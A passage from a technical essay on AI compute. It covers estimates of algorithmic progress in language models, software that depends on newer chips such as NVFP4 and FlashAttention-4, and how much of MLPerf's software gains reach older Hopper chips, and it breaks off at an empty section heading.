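The lower estimates agree with each other, which can make them look more solid than they are. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three between 3 and 4 times a year. One is the 2024 fit by Ho and colleagues, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the third comes from the falling price of running openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The fit counts training operations for predicting text, whereas the price study measures the cost of answering test questions with a finished model. These could easily improve at different rates, so the agreement may be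 partly luck.

### Better data or better algorithms

A rate of tenfold a year is hard to reconcile with how little the designs of language models seem to have changed. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Epoch AI points out that at tenfold a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient over that period, yet the two models are fairly similar as algorithms.

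Better training data probably explains part of the improvement. A model that learns from well-chosen text needs less computation to reach a given level of performance, and all of the estimates above count this as algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for most of that progress. Developers used to train on nearly raw web pages and now use heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms themselves have begun to contribute more, for example through new optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

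Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of better models and better data by experiment. For the model, they moved from the GPT-2 recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model with most of the innovations since. For the data, they moved from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to much larger and better filtered collections such as UltraFineWeb. The data accounted for most of the gain, though they call it naive to conclude that model research mattered much less.

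Other evidence suggests a smaller role for data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a large comparison of datasets in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency. The makers of the best new collection in that comparison claimed a tenfold gain, which is still only a small part of a millionfold gain.

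### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support another explanation, that a few innovations become more valuable as developers use more computation. They first trained small language models with one innovation removed at a time, a method called ablation, and measured how much more computation each model needed to reach the same loss.

Most innovations made little difference. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the model rescales its internal numbers to keep them stable. A newer way of encoding the order of the tokens saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer formula for the model's artificial neurons saved a factor of 1.17. Different schedules for how strongly training adjusts the weights changed the result by less than 5 percent.

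The savings also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four innovations at once, training became only 1.33 times less efficient, rather than the 3.55 times expected from the separate results. They compare reversing a single innovation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, which would make the modern engine look more beneficial than it is. Studies that test innovations separately and multiply the results are therefore likely to overstate the total savings.

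The biggest change in the period was from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017, reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses attention to look back at earlier tokens directly. At the small scale of these experiments, replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer, including all the smaller innovations, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding estimates from other studies for better data and for other changes that the experiments didn't cover raises the factor to about 76. The 2024 fit's estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times as large.

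Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The reducible part of the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is the computation used in training. To match a transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to roughly C^1.4 (0.093 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 1.4). Every tenfold increase in the transformer's computation more than doubles its advantage. The advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold within the experiments and, by extrapolation, would have been about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets.

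A second innovation, in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training data, also depends on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the computation make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model trained to demonstrate it. The two rules give similar results at the scale that Kaplan's group tested, but the disadvantage of the older one grows with the amount of computation.

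Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 operations as a typical budget for 2023. At that scale, they credit the move from LSTMs to early transformers with a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule with 3.7 and everything else with 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the older estimate. The combined gain is about 11.7 doublings, of which transformers account for about 8.5, the Chinchilla rule for 1.9 and everything else for 1.4. Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, the two innovations that depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the doublings.

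At 10^16 operations, the gain over a decade might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that the two-year version of Moore's law gives over the same period. Whether algorithms have outpaced chips therefore depends on how much computation a developer uses. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed would finish 10^16 operations in about ten seconds, while the 2023 budget would take it five months.

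### Why the value of an algorithm depends on computation

If these results are right, algorithmic progress has helped large developers much more than small ones. A university group that can afford only small training runs has gained little from the transformer compared with OpenAI or Google, even though anyone can read how it works. Such innovations are also hard to discover, because a small test may show only a modest benefit or even a loss. Small tests can also overstate a benefit. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

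Measured progress can also continue without any new ideas. The training computation of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who keep training the same kind of modern transformer with computation growing at this rate. The model's efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by 63 percent a year, while its advantage over a plainer transformer would stay at a factor of two. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the baseline algorithm is stated.

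Chip progress and algorithmic progress are partly connected, because cheaper chips let a developer train at a larger scale for the same money, and some algorithms are more useful at larger scale. If training budgets stopped growing, part of what researchers now measure as algorithmic progress would probably stop too.

### How far the small experiments reach

The evidence that some gains depend on scale is better than the evidence for any particular total. Epoch AI objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude, from tiny models to budgets they couldn't test. Over that range, a small error in the exponents leads to a very large error in the total. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if the gap between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the total for 2023 could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even with the curves still passing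 through the measured results at 10^16 operations. In all these cases, transformers and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the gain.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers well, but few have tried this with LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. In a similar case, researchers long believed that SGD, a simple optimiser, was much worse for transformers than the usual one, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly removed the difference. However, an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers gain more from extra computation than LSTMs do.

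The older fits to historical data can't settle whether algorithms improved through a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale or through a steady stream of new ones. In 2024 Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their equation in which the benefit of extra computation could change over time, and these fitted the data almost as well as the version they chose.

Neither Gundlach's experiments nor the 2024 fit covers what has happened since 2023. Epoch AI notes in its review that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Reasoning models were another large step. Epoch AI estimates in the same review that the gain from the early ones on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training computation. However, these models do much more computation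 for each answer, which estimates of training efficiency leave out.

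## Why some software works only on the newest chips

Some software gets its speed from features that only newer chips have, such as circuits for numbers with fewer bits, new instructions for multiplying matrices, or faster links between chips. On an older chip, some of these programs won't start, and others run correctly but no faster than the software they replaced.

### Number formats

The latest chip generations have each added arithmetic on shorter numbers. In a floating-point format (FP) the available values lie closer together near zero, while in an integer format (INT) they are evenly spaced. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists the formats that each chip's matrix circuits can multiply directly:

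| Chip | Introduced | Shortest floating-point format | 4-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 16 bits | yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 8 bits (FP8) | no |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 8 bits (FP8) | no |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 4 bits (FP4) | no |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 4 bits (FP4) | no |

Newer chips have also dropped hardware support for one number format. The A100 has circuits that multiply 4-bit integers four times as fast as 16-bit numbers. Nvidia left these circuits out of Hopper, the design used in the H100, so an H100 has to handle 4-bit integers on its slower general-purpose circuits.

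Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, shows what an older chip can and can't do with short numbers. As *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes it, each weight has one of eight sizes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6), with a plus or minus sign. Every block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix shares one more scale. If the largest weight in a block is 0.6, the block's scale is 0.1, so 6 stands for 0.6. A weight of 0.29 is rounded to 3 times the scale, or 0.30. A weight of 0.52 is rounded further, to 0.60, because the format has nothing between 4 and 6. The block takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, about 3.6 times less than the 256 bits that 16-bit weights would take.

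An H100 can store this block and save the full amount of memory, but its tensor cores can't multiply 4-bit numbers. Before each multiplication, the general-purpose circuits have to look up the code 3, multiply it by 0.1 and send the 16-bit number 0.30 to the tensor cores. The tensor cores then do the same 16-bit multiplication they would have done with the unshortened weight. A B200's tensor cores multiply the 4-bit codes directly and apply the block scales themselves, if the program has also shortened the model's intermediate results to 4 bits.

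How much this matters depends on how many users the chip serves at once. The table below applies the chips' peak speeds to a model with 30 billion weights, which needs about 60 billion operations per token.

| Chip and method | Reading all the weights | Arithmetic for 1 user | Arithmetic for 500 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit weights | 18 ms | 0.06 ms | 30 ms |
| H100, 4-bit weights expanded to 16 bits | 5 ms | 0.06 ms | 30 ms |
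| B200, 4-bit weights and 4-bit arithmetic | 2 ms | 0.007 ms | 3 ms |

With one user, reading the weights limits speed, so storing them in 4 bits makes the H100 about 3.6 times as fast. With 500 users, arithmetic is the limit, and 4-bit storage doesn't make the H100 any faster. The chip could expand the weights to 8 bits and use its FP8 circuits, which would cut the time from 30 milliseconds to 15, but storing the weights in 8 bits would give the same gain.

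Expanding the weights also takes time. In *LiquidGEMM* (2025), a kernel designed to minimize this work still needs seven instructions to turn eight 4-bit weights into 8-bit ones. On AMD's older MI250, which has no 4-bit circuits, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) lists unpacking and rescaling the weights among the most time-consuming parts of running a 4-bit model. Expanding the weights needn't make the model's answers worse, though. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its 4-bit weights convert to FP8 without any loss, so a Hopper chip can use exactly the same weights as a newer one.

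SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · B200 · Precision Comparison* compares two 4-bit versions of a Chinese model with a trillion weights on the same type of chip. The B200 can multiply FP4 numbers directly but has to expand INT4 numbers first. When each user received 55 tokens a second, the chip produced 1,057 tokens a second in FP4, at $0.51 per million tokens, and 344 in INT4, at $1.57 per million. Both versions take up about the same memory, so most of the threefold difference probably comes from the arithmetic, although better FP4 kernels may account for some of it.

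Hopper chips can get a smaller benefit from FP4 in training. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) stored intermediate results and sent them between chips in 4 bits, but did the main multiplications in FP8. On a model with 671 billion weights, this reduced peak memory for intermediate results by 14.8 percent and raised training speed by 12.5 percent.

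### What training in 4 bits costs in accuracy

The speed of 4-bit arithmetic is useful only if the resulting model is good enough. This is harder to achieve in training, because rounding errors can build up over a long run. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit training with complete 16-bit runs on up to a trillion tokens. With 4-bit training, the final loss was up to 1.2 percent higher for a model with 8 billion weights and up to 0.81 percent higher for one with about 30 billion.

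In these runs, Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15 percent of each network in BF16. When they moved every layer of the smaller model to 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. The runs also needed a rounding method whose errors cancel on average. An earlier Nvidia recipe does this by rounding some numbers at random, so that 2.25 becomes 2 three times out of four and 3 otherwise. The new recipe's errors also cancel on average, but they are smaller. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests are a poor guide to whether a 4-bit method will work.

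The scaling exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers gives a rough estimate of how much extra computation would make up for a loss 0.81 percent higher. It would take about 9 percent more computation if more training could reduce all of the loss, or about 30 percent more if it could reduce only a third. A B200's peak speed in 4 bits is four times its speed in 16 bits, so using 4 bits looks worthwhile even if real programs gain much less speed than that.

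*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest published run, in which Nvidia trained a model with 550 billion weights in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. Because there was no equivalent model trained entirely in 16 bits for comparison, Nvidia copied the model at three points and continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The average difference in loss was below 0.4 percent. The copies had already learned from 5 to 16 trillion tokens in 4 bits, so this test could miss damage that a short period in BF16 doesn't repair. Training also broke down twice. Nvidia traced the first failure to a different shortcut, adding up some of the training adjustments in 16 bits instead of 32. It never explained the second, which switching to BF16 didn't fix, and it ended training earlier than planned.

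Differences in loss don't always show up in test scores. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia switched a smaller model to 8-bit training near the end, which improved the loss but brought no lasting gain on any test. A finished model can also lose some accuracy when it runs in 4 bits. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the 4-bit version scores between 2.4 percentage points below and 1.9 points above the 16-bit version. The largest drop, from 24.4 to 22.1 percent on a test of command-line work, is nearly a tenth of the score. Nvidia sells the chips that make 4-bit training attractive, and its researchers produced or co-wrote most of this evidence.

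An older chip can imitate NVFP4 training. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), earlier research did this by rounding numbers to 4 bits, expanding them again and multiplying them in BF16. This is useful for testing a training recipe, but it is slower than ordinary 16-bit training because the rounding adds work.

### FlashAttention-4

Software can depend on a particular chip even when it doesn't use shorter numbers. FlashAttention-4, an attention kernel published in March 2026, does its arithmetic in ordinary 16-bit numbers but is built around circuits that only Blackwell has.

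Attention has three steps. The chip first compares each token with the earlier ones, which is a matrix multiplication that gives a table of scores. It then turns each row of scores into proportions that add up to one, using the formula

proportion for token j = e^(score j) ÷ Σ e^(score k)

where Σ is the sum over all the tokens in the row. This step, known as softmax, needs one exponential for every score. Finally, a second matrix multiplication combines information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. For a text of 32,000 tokens the table has about a billion scores, so FlashAttention kernels work through it in small tiles and never write the whole table to the chip's main memory.

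Blackwell changed the balance between these steps. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that the speed of 16-bit matrix multiplication rose from about 1,000 trillion operations a second on the H100 to 2,250 trillion on the B200. But each of the B200's 148 processors can still calculate only 16 exponentials per clock cycle. The speed of shared memory, a small, fast store inside each processor, also stayed at 128 bytes per cycle.

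For a tile of 128 by 128 scores, with 128 numbers describing each token, the two matrix multiplications in attention take 4 × 128³ operations. A Hopper processor does 4,096 operations per cycle and needs 2,048 cycles, while a Blackwell processor does 8,192 and needs 1,024. At 16 per cycle, the 128² exponentials take 1,024 cycles on both. If a kernel did the steps one after the other, the total would fall only from 3,072 cycles to 2,048, so doubling the matrix speed would make attention 1.5 times as fast. To run twice as fast, the kernel would have to compute all the exponentials while the multiplications run, and on Blackwell the two take equally long.

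FlashAttention-4 works on two tiles at once. While the tensor cores multiply matrices for one tile, other circuits calculate the softmax for the other, and then they swap. The kernel also keeps the two tiles from using the exponential circuits at the same time. Its predecessor, FlashAttention-3, alternated tiles similarly on Hopper, but Blackwell's tensor cores handle tiles twice as large as Hopper's and can run without holding up the rest of the program.

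**The polynomial exponential.** To relieve the exponential circuits, the kernel calculates some of the exponentials with ordinary multiplication and addition. It first converts them to powers of two and then splits each exponent into a whole number n and a fraction f, so that 2^x = 2^n × 2^f. Multiplying by 2^n is almost free, because a floating-point number stores its power of two separately. For the rest, the kernel uses a polynomial, whose coefficients appear in a web post by the developers, also titled *FlashAttention-4*:

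2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For x = 3.5, n is 3 and f is 0.5. The polynomial gives 1.4141, and multiplying by 8 gives 11.3127. The correct answer is 11.3137, so the error is less than one part in ten thousand. Rounding the result to BF16 can add an error about 40 times as large, so the approximation hardly matters. The kernel uses the polynomial for only 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials because the polynomial takes up registers, the scarce storage where a processor keeps the numbers it is working on.

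Exponentials of large scores can be too large for the number format, so the kernel first subtracts the largest score so far from each score. When a later tile contains a larger score, the kernel would normally have to rescale all its earlier results. FlashAttention-4 rescales only if the correction would be larger than a factor of 256. It keeps track of the scale it has used and divides by the correct total at the end, so skipping the step doesn't change the answer.

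On Hopper, the tensor cores write their results to registers, which leaves little room there for other work. Blackwell adds 256 kilobytes of dedicated memory, called tensor memory, beside the tensor cores in each processor. FlashAttention-4 keeps intermediate results there, so the tensor cores can have several multiplications under way while other circuits calculate the softmax.

**Paired-block multiplication.** Training also works backwards through attention to find how to adjust the weights, which takes five matrix multiplications. Zadouri and colleagues estimate that this requires 2,560 cycles of matrix arithmetic per tile but 3,328 cycles of reading and writing shared memory. On Blackwell, two blocks of program threads can carry out one larger multiplication together, each loading only half of one of the matrices. This reduces the shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles, only 5 percent more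 than the arithmetic takes.

On a B200, the finished kernel reached 1,613 trillion operations a second, or 71 percent of the chip's peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's own library, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version written in Triton, a simpler language for programming GPUs. Nvidia has since adopted many of the same techniques, and newer versions of cuDNN are about as fast as the kernel.

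Some of these ideas, most clearly scheduling, don't need Blackwell. A token near the end of a text is compared with more earlier tokens, so some tiles take longer than others. FlashAttention-4 starts the longest ones first so that no processor is left with a long job at the end. Zadouri and colleagues measured gains of 4 to 14 percent from this on the H200, a Hopper chip, and FlashAttention-3 now uses it too. The polynomial and the reduced rescaling are ordinary arithmetic that other chips could also do, but they would probably help an H100 less, since its exponentials take only half as long as its 16-bit multiplications. Tensor memory and paired blocks, however, are physical features that an H100 lacks.

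Software written for an older chip may also fail on a newer one. FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200, because Blackwell no longer supports Hopper's matrix instructions. Nvidia also doubled the exponential circuits in the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, so one of the problems that FlashAttention-4 solves is already smaller there.

### Racks of 72 chips

The largest models also depend on how much memory a group of chips has and how fast the chips can exchange data. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can't hold the model in that format, while eight B200s have more than twice the memory the weights need. The model would fit on the H100s if its weights were stored at 4 bits each.

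DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 256 blocks of weights, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)*, a set of notes on a benchmark by SemiAnalysis, explains why serving software benefits from spreading the experts across many chips. With eight chips, each holds 32 experts per layer, but with 64 chips, each holds only four.

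Suppose that a model has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them, and that every chip serves 100 users. Eight chips process 800 tokens at a time, which makes 6,400 assignments to experts, or an average of 25 tokens per expert. With 64 chips, the average is 200. Because the experts are divided among more chips, each chip reads an eighth as many expert weights from memory and uses each weight for eight times as many tokens. This saves a lot of time when reading weights takes up most of the work.

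But every token now has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back, in every layer. If a token is represented by about 7,000 8-bit numbers and the model has 60 such layers, each chip sends and receives roughly 670 megabytes each time its 100 users get one more token each. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, the NVL72, connects all its chips through NVLink, which carries 900 gigabytes a second each way per chip, so the transfers take less than a millisecond.

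In ordinary servers, NVLink connects only eight chips, and traffic between servers goes over a slower network. At 50 gigabytes a second per chip, a common speed for H100 servers, the same transfers take about 13 milliseconds. A service that gives each user 50 tokens a second has only 20 milliseconds to produce each token, including the transfers. Software can hide part of the delay by calculating for one group of users while it sends data for another. This makes it possible to spread experts over many eight-chip servers, but waiting for the network removes much of the benefit.

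The rack helps by pooling the work of many users, so its advantage disappears when there is only one. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describe a test of TileRT, a program that runs a whole language model as a single continuous kernel. On one eight-chip B200 server, it gave a single user 340 tokens a second, compared with the previous best of 181 from a 72-chip GB300 rack. With 12 users, however, the rack produced about 240 tokens a second per chip, and TileRT produced 160. TileRT's developers also have to plan the kernel in detail for each model, and the public version supports only a few.

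### Four degrees of dependence

When people say that software "needs" a new chip, the obstacle may be the older chip itself or a decision by programmers. The difference matters to people who own older chips.

| Degree | On the chip affected | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot run | The program fails, because the chip lacks an instruction or a circuit | FlashAttention-4's Blackwell kernel on an H100 | Writing a different kernel |
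| Runs without the gain | Results are correct, but the speed-up is missing | NVFP4 arithmetic imitated on an H100 | Nothing, for the arithmetic itself |
| Not yet ported | The chip could do the work, but nobody has written the code | 4-bit weights on Huawei's Ascend chips until 2026 | Programmers' time |
| Support withdrawn | Existing programs run, but new versions leave the chip out | Nvidia's V100 under CUDA 13 | A decision by the manufacturer |

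The owner of an older chip may lose little when a program can't run on it. An H100 can't use the Blackwell version of FlashAttention-4, for example, but it can use FlashAttention-3, which calculates the same thing and suits its circuits. The owner can lose more when a program runs on the older chip without the speed gain, because the missing circuits make every multiplication slower and rewriting the program can't add them.

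Missing code is easy to mistake for a limit of the chip. Huawei's Ascend chips could multiply 4-bit weights by 16-bit numbers, but they had no kernel for it until *W4A16 Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication on Decoupled Architecture* (2026) supplied one. New chips can lack code too. According to *Marlin and friends*, a personal wiki on kernels, one popular library's NVFP4 code did not yet support the consumer versions of Blackwell in early 2026.

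Software can also lack the code a new model needs to use a chip fully. The instructions in *kimi k3 nvfp4*, a 4-bit version of a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tell users to avoid the fast 4-bit code in SGLang, a popular serving program, because that code doesn't include the unusual formula the model uses for its artificial neurons. Users have to run kernels that expand the weights instead, so even a chip with 4-bit circuits doesn't make full use of those circuits.

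A chip can also lose software support it once had. CUDA is the software platform that programs use to run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's *What’s New and Important in CUDA Toolkit 13.0* announces that developers can no longer use the new version to build programs for generations before Turing, which Nvidia introduced in 2018. This excludes the P100 and the V100, Nvidia's main AI chips of 2016 and 2017. Nvidia calls these older generations "feature-complete". Developers can still build for them with CUDA 12.9, and for three years Nvidia will maintain the last driver that supports them.

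A V100 will therefore keep running the programs it runs today, but as libraries move to CUDA 13, its owner will have to stay with old versions or find someone to maintain them. The A100 and newer chips remain supported. If Nvidia drops later chips at a similar age, about eight years after their introduction, the A100 will lose support around 2028, though Nvidia hasn't committed to such a schedule.

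### The hardware lottery

Chips also influence software more slowly, by affecting which kinds of model researchers choose to develop. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named after cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Ideas that suit current machines badly can look like failures for decades. Neural networks are one of the paper's examples. Researchers had worked out the main methods by the 1980s, but the networks became practical only when GPUs, built for video games, turned out to be good at matrix arithmetic.

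A similar process may be happening now. Computer Architecture Today, a blog by specialists in chip design, argues that modern chips concentrate on matrix multiplication and the few other operations that commercially successful models need. A model that needs other operations runs slowly from the start, so fewer people work on it, and chip makers have less reason to support it.

In a recent example involving number formats, export controls helped determine which chips a model suits. Baseten, which runs models for customers, notes in *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell* that Chinese developers can't get Blackwell chips and design for Hopper instead. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking to work with INT4 weights. LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, chose INT4 for its own training software because chips older than Blackwell support it better than FP4 (LMSYS, 2026). On new chips, however,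 INT4 was three times slower than FP4 in SemiAnalysis's comparison, and Baseten converts the model to NVFP4 before running it on Blackwell. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 uses a 4-bit floating-point format for its weights, according to *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*.

Hooker's argument is hard to test, because nobody knows how well the neglected ideas would have done with chips designed for them. The lottery may help explain the success of transformers, which suit GPUs much better than LSTMs do because a chip can process all the tokens of a training text at once. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage that Gundlach and colleagues measured was in the number of operations, which doesn't depend on how fast a chip performs them. Some of that advantage could still come from popularity that began with the hardware, since LSTMs have had much less tuning.

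A good fit with existing chips is also a real merit to anyone who pays for computing. Chip designers also adapt their chips to models. Nvidia added FP4 circuits after researchers showed that models still work with short numbers, and the GB300's extra exponential circuits speed up a step that transformers made important. The lottery therefore favours small changes to popular model designs, which chip makers can support within a generation or two, over designs that would need a different kind of chip.

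## How much of the software gain reaches older chips

Software alone made Nvidia's GB300 much faster at running DeepSeek-R1 on MLPerf within six months. It is unclear how much of that gain would have reached an older Hopper chip, because Nvidia's published 2026 results for this test include no Hopper system. Indirect evidence suggests roughly half, but anything from none to nearly all is possible.

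The speed gap between old and new chips varies widely with the workload. With current software on both, a B200 is about twice as fast as an H100 on small image models. When a large language model has to answer each user quickly, a GB300 can produce up to 100 times as many tokens as an H100.

### MLPerf and InferenceX

Most published comparisons come from two tests. The older one is MLPerf Inference, whose results come out twice a year. MLCommons (2026), the consortium of companies and research groups that runs it, describes the test's measurements as reproducible and neutral between chip designs.

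In the DeepSeek-R1 test, a system answers 4,388 questions. The questions cover mathematics, general knowledge and programming, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). MLCommons sets the model, the questions and the minimum accuracy, which is 99 percent of what the model scores with 16-bit numbers. Under the "server" rules, the first token must arrive within two seconds, and each user must then receive at least 12.5 tokens a second. The "offline" rules set no time limit, so only total output counts. A stricter "interactive" version, added in 2026, requires about 67 tokens a second. Entrants choose everything else, including the number format, the serving software and how many chips to use.

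Entering MLPerf is voluntary, and most entrants are companies that make, sell or rent out chips. When the DeepSeek-R1 test began in 2025, only Nvidia's platform had results. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that AMD still hadn't submitted any by April 2026 and that Google didn't enter its newest TPU. MLPerf therefore shows what skilled engineers can get out of a chip that their company wants to promote. Few companies have a reason to put that effort into a chip from 2022, which probably explains why recent Hopper results are hard to find.

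SemiAnalysis runs the other test, InferenceX, itself. According to *About InferenceX*, every result comes from a public script that anyone with the same chips can rerun, and SemiAnalysis repeats the tests whenever the software changes. The basic tests fix the length of the text, for example at 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and measure output per chip at many speeds per user. A newer version, AgentX, imitates recorded sessions of AI coding agents, including their pauses and growing histories.

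InferenceX covers chips as old as the A100, so it can show how new software affects their performance. Nvidia and AMD lend the hardware and their engineers help tune it, so InferenceX isn't fully independent of the chip makers. Its basic tests use random text and don't let the system reuse earlier work, so real services should perform somewhat better. In early 2026, its accuracy check was a set of easy school mathematics problems, a weaker safeguard than MLPerf's.

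### Separating the chip from the software

Separating the effect of a new chip from that of new software requires four results, one for each chip with each version of the software. Nvidia's server results for DeepSeek-R1 include three of them. In September 2025 Nvidia reported 2,907 tokens a second for each GB300 and 556 for each Hopper chip. The Hopper figure was Nvidia's own measurement, which MLCommons didn't verify. In April 2026 Nvidia reported 8,064 tokens a second for each GB300, in a system that the cloud company Nebius entered.

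The fourth number, Hopper with 2026 software, is missing. The table's 1.5x gain for Hopper is an assumption, taken from the H100's reported one-year gain on another model, Llama 2 70B. NVIDIA's *Speed Demon* attributes Hopper's improvement on that model to better software.

| Tokens a second per chip | Software of September 2025 | Software of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 556 | 834 (assumed) |
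| GB300 | 2,907 | 8,064 |

Going from the old chip and old software to the new chip and new software raises speed 14.5-fold. How much of this the chip contributes depends on which change comes first:

- New chip first: 556 → 2,907 → 8,064. The chip contributes 5.2x and the software 2.8x.
- New software first: 556 → 834 → 8,064. The software contributes 1.5x and the chip 9.7x.

Neither order is more correct than the other, so a fair way to divide the credit is to average them. Because the gains multiply, the right average is the square root of the product:

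chips: √(5.2 × 9.7) ≈ 7.1

software: √(1.5 × 2.8) ≈ 2.0

On these figures, the chip accounts for nearly three quarters of the doublings and software for just over a quarter. But the average hides what an owner of Hopper chips would want to know. The same total can also be written as

14.5 ≈ 5.2 × 1.5 × 1.85

Here 5.2 is the GB300's initial lead, and 1.5 is the general software gain, which both chips receive. The remaining 1.85 is the chip-tied gain, which only the GB300 receives and which widens its lead from 5.2x to 9.7x.

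Even the initial 5.2x lead came partly from software that needs the newer chip. The GB300 system was already doing much of its arithmetic in NVFP4, a number format that Hopper's circuits can't multiply.

### What Hopper might have gained

Everything in this calculation except the 14.5-fold total and the initial lead depends on the assumed 1.5x. The next table shows how the results change under other assumptions. Its last column measures the software gain in doublings, so a chip that gained 1.5x while another gained 2.8x received 40 percent of the other's gain.

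| Hopper's assumed gain | Reason for the assumption | GB300's lead in 2026 | Average credit to chips | Average credit to software | Software gain that reaches Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0x | Hopper's software was already mature | 14.5x | 8.7x | 1.7x | 0% |
| 1.5x | H100's one-year gain on Llama 2 70B | 9.7x | 7.1x | 2.0x | 40% |
| 1.9x | Hopper benefits equally from better scheduling | 7.8x | 6.4x | 2.3x | 60% |
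| 2.8x | Hopper gains as much as the GB300 | 5.2x | 5.2x | 2.8x | 100% |

The best evidence for the first row comes from *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), which tracked the same chips from October 2025 to February 2026. An eight-chip server of H200s, the later Hopper model, ran DeepSeek-R1 no faster at the end than at the beginning, while the B200's output doubled at some speeds per user. Patel and colleagues explain that Nvidia's software for Hopper had been excellent from the start and was already close to the chip's limit on this task. However, the H200 and the B200 used different serving programs, which may account for part of the difference.

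The third row is based on what changed in the GB300's software. Nvidia attributes the gain to faster kernels, merging several kernels into one, and spreading incoming requests more evenly over the chips. The last of these has no obvious connection to Blackwell. It also seems to have mattered a lot, because the gain was much larger under the server rules, where requests arrive over time, than under the offline rules (2.8x against 1.7x). Under the server rules, the GB300 reached 50 percent of its offline speed in September 2025 and 82 percent by April 2026. Hopper had reached 44 percent in 2025. If better scheduling had raised Hopper to 82 percent too, and nothing else had improved, its server speed would have increased about 1.9-fold.

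Hopper therefore probably had more room for improvement in MLPerf's server test than in the InferenceX test where it did not improve. A gain between 1.0x and 1.9x seems most likely, which would mean that between 0 and 60 percent of the software gain reached Hopper. A gain of 2.8x is hard to believe, because some of the new kernels must have been written for circuits specific to Blackwell.

A new chip also gains more because its software starts out worse. When Patel and colleagues tested the GB300, it was only 1.1 times as fast as the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic, although Nvidia rates it at 1.5 times. They suspected that programmers hadn't finished tuning software for it. Gains that bring a new chip up to its rated speed seem specific to that chip, but they end once the software is mature. Six months after a launch is therefore a bad time to estimate how fast older chips will fall behind as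 software improves.

### Software gains that older chips share

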